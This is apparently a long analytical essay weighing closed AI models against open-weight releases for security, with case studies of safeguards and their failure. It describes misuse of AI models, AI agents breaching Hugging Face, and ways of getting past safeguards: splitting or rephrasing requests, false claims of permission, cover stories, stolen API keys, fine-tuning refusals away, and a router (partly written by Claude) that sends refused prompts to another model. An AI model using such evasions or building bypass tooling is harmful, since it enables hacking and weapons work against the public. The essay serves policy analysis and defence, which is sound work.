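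The backlog has since grown. Anthropic says its models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, more than half of the flaws without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches.

The proportion of flaws patched, shown in the last column of the table above, is about one in eight. At that rate, a public release of the same model would probably help attackers more than defenders. The real proportion is likely to be higher, because many reports are recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But a published patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic says they often take a long time to do so.

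Outside experts have questioned the numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says that publishing the details too early would put users at risk. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the public records on behalf of the security company VulnCheck after nearly five months. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

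These criticisms make the project look less impressive and the backlog less dangerous, since many of the unpatched flaws may be minor. Neither critic disputes that flaws take much longer to fix than to find.

The project gives defenders a head start of uncertain length. In June, when the project added about 150 organisations, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. In a joint report covered by CyberScoop, three security groups concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

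### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share open-weight models and data. Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

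The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, but the agents had left a record of more than 17,000 actions. Most of these had failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they gradually gave the agents a way in. Failed attempts take an AI agent very little effort, while defenders still have to read through the whole record to find the actions that worked.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI for this too. It first tried leading closed models, which it did not name. Its requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attacker's data and the exposed credentials stayed in-house.

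Five days after that account appeared, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and nobody had meant to attack Hugging Face. The breach is therefore not a case of criminals using an open-weight model, but it does show how safeguards can hinder a defender while an attacker works without them.

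Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. David Sacks went further, saying that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

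### Open weights or vetted access?

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers because attackers don't respect guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to provide those capabilities to everyone. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model during an emergency, but defenders can lose access to a closed one. In June, for example, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards.

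The main alternative is for AI companies to check who defenders are and then relax the safeguards for them. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren explains that safeguards struggle without such checks because legitimate security work and criminal hacking can look identical, with only the user's intent separating them. He describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, which he got mostly by telling the models he had permission. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. But his example supports vetting, since a company that verifies its users doesn't have to take their word that they have permission.

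Such programmes existed before the breach. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the one OpenAI launched in February, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. So a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* was not quite right to say that no leading company offered legitimate responders a way to get verified access. But these programmes are of little use to a company that applies only once it needs help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* aims to answer applications within seven business days, but the Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days. A self-hosted model also takes preparation, as Hugging Face's advice implies.

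Vetting gives AI companies a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Under Anthropic's current rules, individuals can get only the lowest of three levels of access, and the company reviews applicants for the highest level together with the US government. It also normally keeps customers' data to check for misuse, so a company like Hugging Face would lose some of the privacy it valued. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced tools, but by June it had given Mythos Preview to roughly two hundred organisations.

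Still, vetted access can give defenders a better model than attackers have, which open weights can't. This matters most for finding and fixing flaws before someone exploits them. Hugging Face instead needed a model it could use privately that would read malicious code without refusing, and an already public model was sufficient. Its experience is a good reason to keep such models available, but a weak reason to publish the weights of a much stronger hacking model.

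Open weights could matter more to defenders that no American company will vet, but many of them lack the staff and hardware to run a large model during an attack. A small clinic with one part-time technician would probably gain more from software that its supplier patches promptly and updates automatically.

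## Which safeguards does a closed model have that a released one loses?

A closed service can make other checks besides vetting users. Most of them also run outside the model, so they aren't included when someone downloads it.

### One request, layer by layer

In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months, to spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine researchers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the case and its outcome.

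The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which works best against blunt requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing spyware, but refused less consistently once the user split the work into small tasks. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A released model keeps its refusal training only until someone removes it.

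In the chikungunya case, a classifier stopped the request. Anthropic says it blocked every exchange connected with the application. A company can update its classifiers without retraining the model, but someone who runs a released model on their own hardware can leave them out.

A single request often reveals little, so companies also monitor what accounts do over time. The blocked application led Anthropic's staff to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin, and used a service that keeps no record of what customers write. When people host a model themselves, the developer cannot monitor how they use it.

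Identity checks are meant to catch this kind of evasion. If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. Anthropic also reserves some abilities for vetted users. It restricts many biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons on its Fable 5 model, and it sends riskier security work through its Cyber Verification Program. Anyone can download a publicly released model without being vetted.

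Anthropic banned the accounts in May and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised their location. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The scientists on the platform also continued to reach Claude through services that keep no records. The ban took the operator some time and effort to get around, but someone who runs a released model on their own hardware doesn't face even that obstacle, because they have no account to ban.

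A company that runs a closed model can also use what it learns from one case of misuse to improve the safeguards for all users. For example, Anthropic recently launched classifiers for work on explosives and weapons, and says it has used its findings from weapons cases to improve its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this helps only if people adopt it. Anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once attackers have the weights, the company can't add safeguards or revoke access.

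Finally, a company can withdraw a closed model. One researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 to plan experiments on bird flu, and had to switch models when Anthropic retired it. A person with a downloaded model can use it as long as they have a machine that runs it.

*Structured access* (2022), an early paper on the subject, explains why a released model loses these safeguards together. It argues that a developer who wants to control how people use a model must also control who can modify and copy it.

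| Safeguard | Closed service | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes, unless the host runs a stripped copy | Yes, until someone removes it |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes | If the host adds them | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring | Yes, if the company keeps records | If the host does it | No |
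| Identity checks and tiered access | Yes | If the host requires them | No |
| Bans | Yes, but users may return | Yes, but users can go elsewhere | No |
| Later patches | Reach all users of the service | If the host installs them | If the user installs them |
| Withdrawal | Yes | The host can stop running the model, but copies remain | No |

### When a hosting company runs the model

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company can filter requests, monitor accounts and ban customers much as the developer of a closed model can, but it has to choose to do so and pay for it. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss will in some contexts need to add safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's own products.

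A strict host may lose its worst customers to a lax one, since both can offer the same model. Software can automate the switch. The developer of the platform in the chikungunya case programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and later wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not name the other models, so they may have been closed ones with weaker safeguards.

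People who lack the hardware to run a large model still depend on companies to host it. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when those companies stop serving it, even though existing copies remain.

A developer can also host a model before releasing its weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.ai could use every safeguard in the table. Staging a release this way helps a developer find problems while it can still fix them, but it doesn't help with problems that appear after the weights are published.

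### How GLM-5.2 behaves as released

Many users never remove a model's safeguards, so how a released model behaves with them intact also matters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers without adding filters, as a self-hosting user might.

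Testers gave GLM-5.2 thirty hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when they tried thirty publicly known jailbreaks and used whichever worked best. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 was much more willing to help when nobody mentioned a bad purpose. In ten other tasks, the testers gave it a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked it to build an attack. It never refused, although each task could run to 300 steps. Legitimate researchers do similar work, but a criminal can easily leave out the purpose, so refusals that depend on a stated bad purpose offer little protection.

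GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was right. CAISI left the American companies' classifiers on, so the comparison is fair for what users get, but it can't separate the effect of better refusal training from that of the classifiers.

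All of these results understate how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI did not test a copy with its safeguards removed, and it notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. It also did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service or other hosts, where additional filters might have produced different results.

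### What closed safeguards have caught

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of misuse: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons, biology and illicit distillation, which means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. The company stopped some operations when they had barely begun, but others had already done a great deal of harm. The table lists the main examples outside biology.

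| Area | Who used Claude | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Hacking | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Stole over a terabyte of data from one technology company, and data on about 200 business customers of another |
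| Hacking | Group in Hunan, China | Targeted about fifty organisations, and took student data from a company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| Hacking | French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and published a searchable database of people linked to a political movement |
| Influence | French advertising agency | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little sign of real readers |
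| Influence | Russian operative in the Central African Republic | Broadcast propaganda daily on a local radio station |
| Surveillance | Consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Built a system, now in use, to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Surveillance | Two Iranian units | Put into use a malicious browser extension that collected people's identities |
| Weapons | Group in northern Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
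| Weapons | Russian freelancers | Tested software for a swarm of attack drones in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| Weapons | Chinese military researcher | Built 12 versions of a program for choosing air-defence targets, with a default scenario set in Taiwan |
| Weapons | Chinese user with suspected links to a defence manufacturer | Drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of over 200 pages |
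| Fraud | Chinese maker of dating apps | Used over 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Distillation | Alibaba | Collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude and used them to help train its Qwen models |

All four groups of hackers had stolen data before Anthropic stopped them, though monitoring may have prevented further thefts. Anthropic had more success with influence campaigns, which it can sometimes detect while people are still writing the material. Most of the content it found attracted little or no real engagement, although many influence campaigns fail to find an audience anyway.

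A ban also can't take back what a model has already produced. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but did not affect the system. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that do not need Claude. A closed model's output can be as hard to recall as downloaded weights, though a ban stops the user from asking for more.

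In one of the biology cases, classifiers limited the help that a bird flu researcher got from Claude but didn't prevent it. The researcher wanted to adapt the virus to mammals and probably had physical samples. They exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. The project was still at a very early stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude helped mostly with clerical data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

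This is good evidence that a classifier can limit harm even when a user gets past the location and identity checks. But the benefit depends on what else the researcher could use. If a self-hosted model had been as good at biology as the blocked ones, they could have switched to it.

In another case, a reseller gave more than a dozen customers access to Claude. One used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a full grant application in about an hour. The application proposed experiments with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to find genes that help them evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block it because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

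The last two biology cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the catalogue also covered toxins that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so by design they let most of this work through.

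Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, admitted that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The cases are therefore better evidence that intent is hard to judge than of how many people are trying to make weapons. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only through programmes for trusted users, with records of what those users do. A developer cannot limit access or keep those records once anyone can download the model.

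### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what typical misuse looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each user's actions with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of the 832 users used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 560 (67%) developing malicious software with it. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 tended to score highest on a risk scale that adds together the threat the user poses, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

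The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a real shift towards live attacks, but say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail, so the percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned, let alone for people it never noticed.

A spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the highest possible score. Its operators used 30 techniques, but dozens of users with medium scores used about as many. The operators stood out because they had built a system in which Claude linked the stages of an attack and carried them out largely without human help. A filter that judges one request at a time could easily miss this, because each step may look like ordinary security work. Recognising it requires a record of the account's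 actions across steps, which the developer of a self-hosted model never has.

### Where closed safeguards fail

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 7%. Banning the attacker after three failures would then cut their overall chance of success from 50% to about 19%. But bans do little to stop an attacker who can open a new account after each one, and someone who hosts a released model themselves can make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing.

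Stricter classifiers would stop more misuse, but they would also block more legitimate work. Hugging Face, for example, could not use closed models to investigate its own breach. A classifier that stopped the venom project might also have stopped the search for new painkillers. Companies can relax safeguards for people they have vetted, but only if they know who is using the account.

Criminals often get around this by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed this traffic with the key owners' own. Checking the owners' identities would not have revealed the activist.

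Some companies sell fine-tuning services, which are another weakness. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of tampering used them. However, the company can inspect the training data and test the altered model before running it. *Structured access* describes this kind of arrangement, in which users can make only the changes the developer authorises.

Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. A thief could remove the safeguards, as users of released models can, and might have a more capable model than any publicly available.

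At least one criminal group has tried to use a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet launched. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen approaches to reach the model, but failed. Anthropic says the group obtained API keys from a company that works with AI models but never got into Anthropic's own systems.

Distillation can pass on some of a closed model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of distilling its models, and attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days to one of them, Z.ai. It says Z.ai's staff gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could give a model dangerous abilities even when the copied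 answers contained little about dangerous subjects. A model distilled from Claude does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and The Next Web notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims by US intelligence.

Almost all the evidence that closed safeguards catch misuse comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic chooses which cases to investigate and publish, and it profits if customers and governments think closed models are safer. Outsiders support parts of its account. Microsoft had already described the Russian group's attacks through hotel wifi, and independent investigators tipped Anthropic off about the propaganda in the Central African Republic. But outsiders cannot check most other details, especially in biology, where the company withholds the names of institutions, countries and pathogens.

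Anthropic also found no misuse of Fable or its even more restricted Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was available for only part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. The share of misuse that its safeguards stop is therefore unknown.

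## How quickly are safeguards removed from released models?

Anyone who runs a released model on their own hardware can leave out the filters, so refusal training is often the only safeguard left. It rarely lasts long, and people have posted copies of leading models with the refusals removed within days of release. The developer of one removal tool says he needed 90 minutes for a Google model. Removal costs very little for a small model, while the best-documented recent case for a very large model cost a few thousand dollars.

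### Why refusals come off easily

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. If the text includes chemistry papers and discussions of software flaws, the model learns about poisons and hacking too. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until a refusal becomes its most likely response to such requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Refusing well even requires some of that knowledge, since a model can't recognise a disguised request for a nerve agent without any information about nerve agents.

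Jailbreaks are good evidence that the knowledge remains. If rewording a request gets a correct and detailed answer, the details must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning results also support this. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got a model with 70 billion weights to answer harmful requests by fine-tuning it on 64 examples. That is far too few to teach a model chemistry or programming, but enough to change whether the model answered.

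Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the model. In a 2024 paper described by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that this part could determine whether a model refused a request, and that models became much more willing to answer without it. Whoever removes it can leave almost everything else alone, which helps explain why a stripped model can be nearly as capable as the original.

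Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, probably because every example rewards answering and none rewards declining.

Successful data filtering is much harder to undo, because the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover and an attacker has to supply it.

### The first studies

In October 2023, three months after Meta released its Llama 2 models, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Because the model was closed, they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which cost less than 20 cents. They found the same weakness in Llama 2. Training on ordinary, harmless data also made models refuse less, though the effect was smaller.

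In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model to undo its safety training. They spent less than $200 and used a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Afterwards, the model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests, and its scores on two general tests hardly changed.

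Removal was already cheap in 2023, but it took some skill, because somebody had to collect suitable examples and run the training. Software has since automated much of that work. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, as saying that the job used to need a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His company tests models for AI developers, so he benefits if people take the problem seriously. A $400 laptop could also handle only small models.

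### Time, computing, money and ability

News reports about models stripped of their safeguards often confuse how soon after release someone removes the safeguards, how much computing the removal takes, what it costs, and how capable the model is afterward. A model can do badly on one of these and well on another. For example, a removal that takes ten minutes may leave the model much less capable, while an expensive one may be finished the day after release if someone has enough GPUs.

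The time from a model's release to the first copy without safeguards limits how long a developer or government has to react. The shortest figure comes from the developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards, who told the Financial Times that he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. He is not a neutral source, since the claim advertises his software, but Google did not dispute that this can happen and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

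The safeguards on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, lasted a little longer. Z.ai launched the model on August 14, 2026, and says it held back the weights for two more weeks to finish safety evaluations and hardening. Modified copies were online within days of the weights' release, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post that relays the findings of an Anthropic report. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported that week that by August 31 a start-up was offering a commercial version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, though the start-up says its version still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The hardening may have improved the original model, but it delayed the stripped copies by a few days at most.

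In May 2026, the Financial Times used an automated tool in a test with Alice to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. Llama 3.3 had been public since December 2024, so the test measured how long removal takes, not how soon after a release someone does it.

For large models, people usually measure the work of removing safeguards in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). According to Vonk, Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which would take about a day and a half on 64 GPUs. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU hours, which would take under ten hours on the same 64 GPUs.

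Anthropic puts the cost of removing the safeguards at roughly $4,400 for its own attempt and about $1,200 for an experienced team. Both figures work out at $2 per GPU hour, so they appear to cover only GPU rental and not salaries. Even so, the cost is tiny next to the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model. It is also paid only once, so if one group spends $1,200 and a thousand people use the result, the removal costs $1.20 per user.

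The stripped GLM-5.3 refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. But someone with the opposite interest, who published a separate stripped copy, claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which makes it less likely that Anthropic exaggerated.

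The table gives the available figures for each case.

| Model and who altered it | Release to stripped copy | Computing time | Money | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, researchers, 2023 | No figure | No figure, but one GPU was enough | Under $200 | Similar scores on two general tests |
| Llama 3.3, Financial Times, 2026 | No figure | Under 10 minutes | No figure, but no specialist hardware | No figure |
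| Gemma 4, developer of a removal tool, 2026 | Within 90 minutes | Under 90 minutes | No figure | No figure |
| GLM-5.3, Anthropic, 2026 | Days, for copies by other people | 2,200 GPU hours, or about 600 with experience | $4,400, or about $1,200 with experience | No drop on science questions |
| 21 smaller models, TamperBench, 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | At least 90% of the original score on a general test, by design |

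The table gives no ability figures for the fastest removals. The ten-minute removal in one row and the undiminished science score in another come from very different models and methods, so it would be a mistake to combine them.

An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic report that Vonk relays, tested ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulations. Success rates ranged from 64%, for giving the unaltered model a cover story, to 100%, for using a copy with altered weights. The cover story did not work on Claude. When a model's refusals are this weak, removing them makes misuse more convenient but helps attackers less than the drop in refusals suggests.

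### Testing 21 models in the same way

It is hard to tell from separate cases whether some models resist tampering better than others, because every tester uses a different method and set of requests. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

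The study tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidents by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on various forms of harmful data, and one changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without altering the weights. Each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering was tried with 40 different settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. Trying many settings matters because a model can seem robust if the tester chooses poor ones, whereas a real attacker can keep trying.

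After each trial, the tampered model answered a set of harmful requests. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1. A plain refusal scored 0, and an answer that complied scored higher the more specific and convincing it was.

A tampered model can score well on this test while losing much of its ability. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen model for harmfulness alone, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted a trial only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on the knowledge and reasoning test. The undefended Llama model scored about 45%, so a tampered copy had to score at least 40.5%.

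Even with this limit, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of method made little difference. The most effective kind of tampering, which combines fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreaks, averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 for a version of it that uses less compute.

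Some of the harmfulness was present before tampering. One Mistral model scored 0.64 for harmfulness before anyone altered it, so it had few refusals for tampering to remove. Harmless fine-tuning had a much milder effect than malicious fine-tuning. The undefended Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

More safety training before release did not reliably help. Qwen models that had gone through the developer's later stages of training, which usually include refusal training, scored somewhat lower after tampering than versions that hadn't. One of the smaller models averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for the version without the later training. Llama models that had gone through the later stages scored higher than versions that hadn't. Hossain and colleagues think this is because the later training made the Llama models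 better at answering questions in general, and so better at answering harmful ones once tampering had removed the refusals.

The five models with added defences did little better than the rest. One defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only 18% of the general questions correctly even before any tampering, against 45% for the undefended one. Most of this drop in accuracy came from wrong answers, and part came from ignoring the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood full-strength attacks. Some worked well against a weak attack, in the best case lowering the score from 0.56 to 0.07. That attack allowed only brief training on data that was 98% harmless, and nobody can enforce those limits on a person who has the weights.

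In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Fine-tuning on harmful data brought a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and its 8-billion version to 0.81. Llama reached 0.93 at 70 billion weights and 0.83 at 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues call these results preliminary because they tried only one or two kinds of tampering, with 30 settings for each. The strongest open-weight models are larger still, so Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 is more relevant to them.

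A high score also doesn't mean that the answers would work. The grader judges whether an answer is specific and convincing, and instructions can be both yet contain an error that makes them fail. The test by the Financial Times and Alice has the same limitation. Its Llama model, with its safeguards removed, gave the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to give, but standard toxicology references also list that figure. Such tests show that refusals are gone, but they don't measure uplift.

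### How many stripped models there are

Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. Many were still there in November, although the site had taken down one version of GLM-5.3 that its creator advertised for cyberattacks.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (October 2025) drew on 8,608 collections of model files. Around the end of that year, Casper found about 7,000 models by searching Hugging Face for two words, as reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Each of the three counts depends on different labels and search terms, so the decline from one to the next doesn't show that stripped models are becoming rarer.

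Michigan Public gives a more useful comparison, which counts only models with a label for one method of removing safeguards. Hugging Face listed about 600 of these models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. Some of this growth probably came from people switching from older methods, since the technique was new in 2024. All these counts depend on how uploaders label their models. They miss unlabelled copies and copies on other sites, and they can include several repackaged versions of the same model.

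The developer of the removal tool says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. The total doesn't measure the number of users, because one person can download many models, or the same model several times.

Downloading a stripped model isn't misuse either. Schwartz says such models are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher told NPR that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Other people dislike having a model refuse reasonable questions. The downloads show large demand for models that don't refuse, but not how much of it comes from people who intend harm.

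### Running the largest models

Most people can't run the strongest stripped models at home. GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, as Vonk points out. Small models are easy to strip and run on a laptop, but they are less capable, so the easiest removals are weak evidence about the most dangerous models.

Removing a large model's safeguards is a one-off expense, but every user has to pay to run the model. Renting hardware makes this affordable because users don't have to buy a data centre. Vonk reports that an eight-hour task on GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Renting hardware to run a copy of the full model without safeguards would probably cost considerably more, especially for someone who was its only user.

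## Can safeguards be built to survive release?

Attackers can quickly remove refusal training because it changes how a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Researchers have tried two main ways to make safeguards more durable. Some train the finished model so that further training can't easily undo its safeguards. Others filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material and an attacker has to teach it. Filtering has held up much longer in tests, although a paper from October 2026 disputes the reason.

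### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that makes it do badly on questions about dangerous biology. Each round of TAR then goes as follows:

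1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might. (In a step, the computer processes a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights.)
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has regained.
3. Measure how much worse the original model has become at harmless tasks.
4. Adjust the original's weights to reduce both problems, throw away the copy, and repeat with another attack.

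For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

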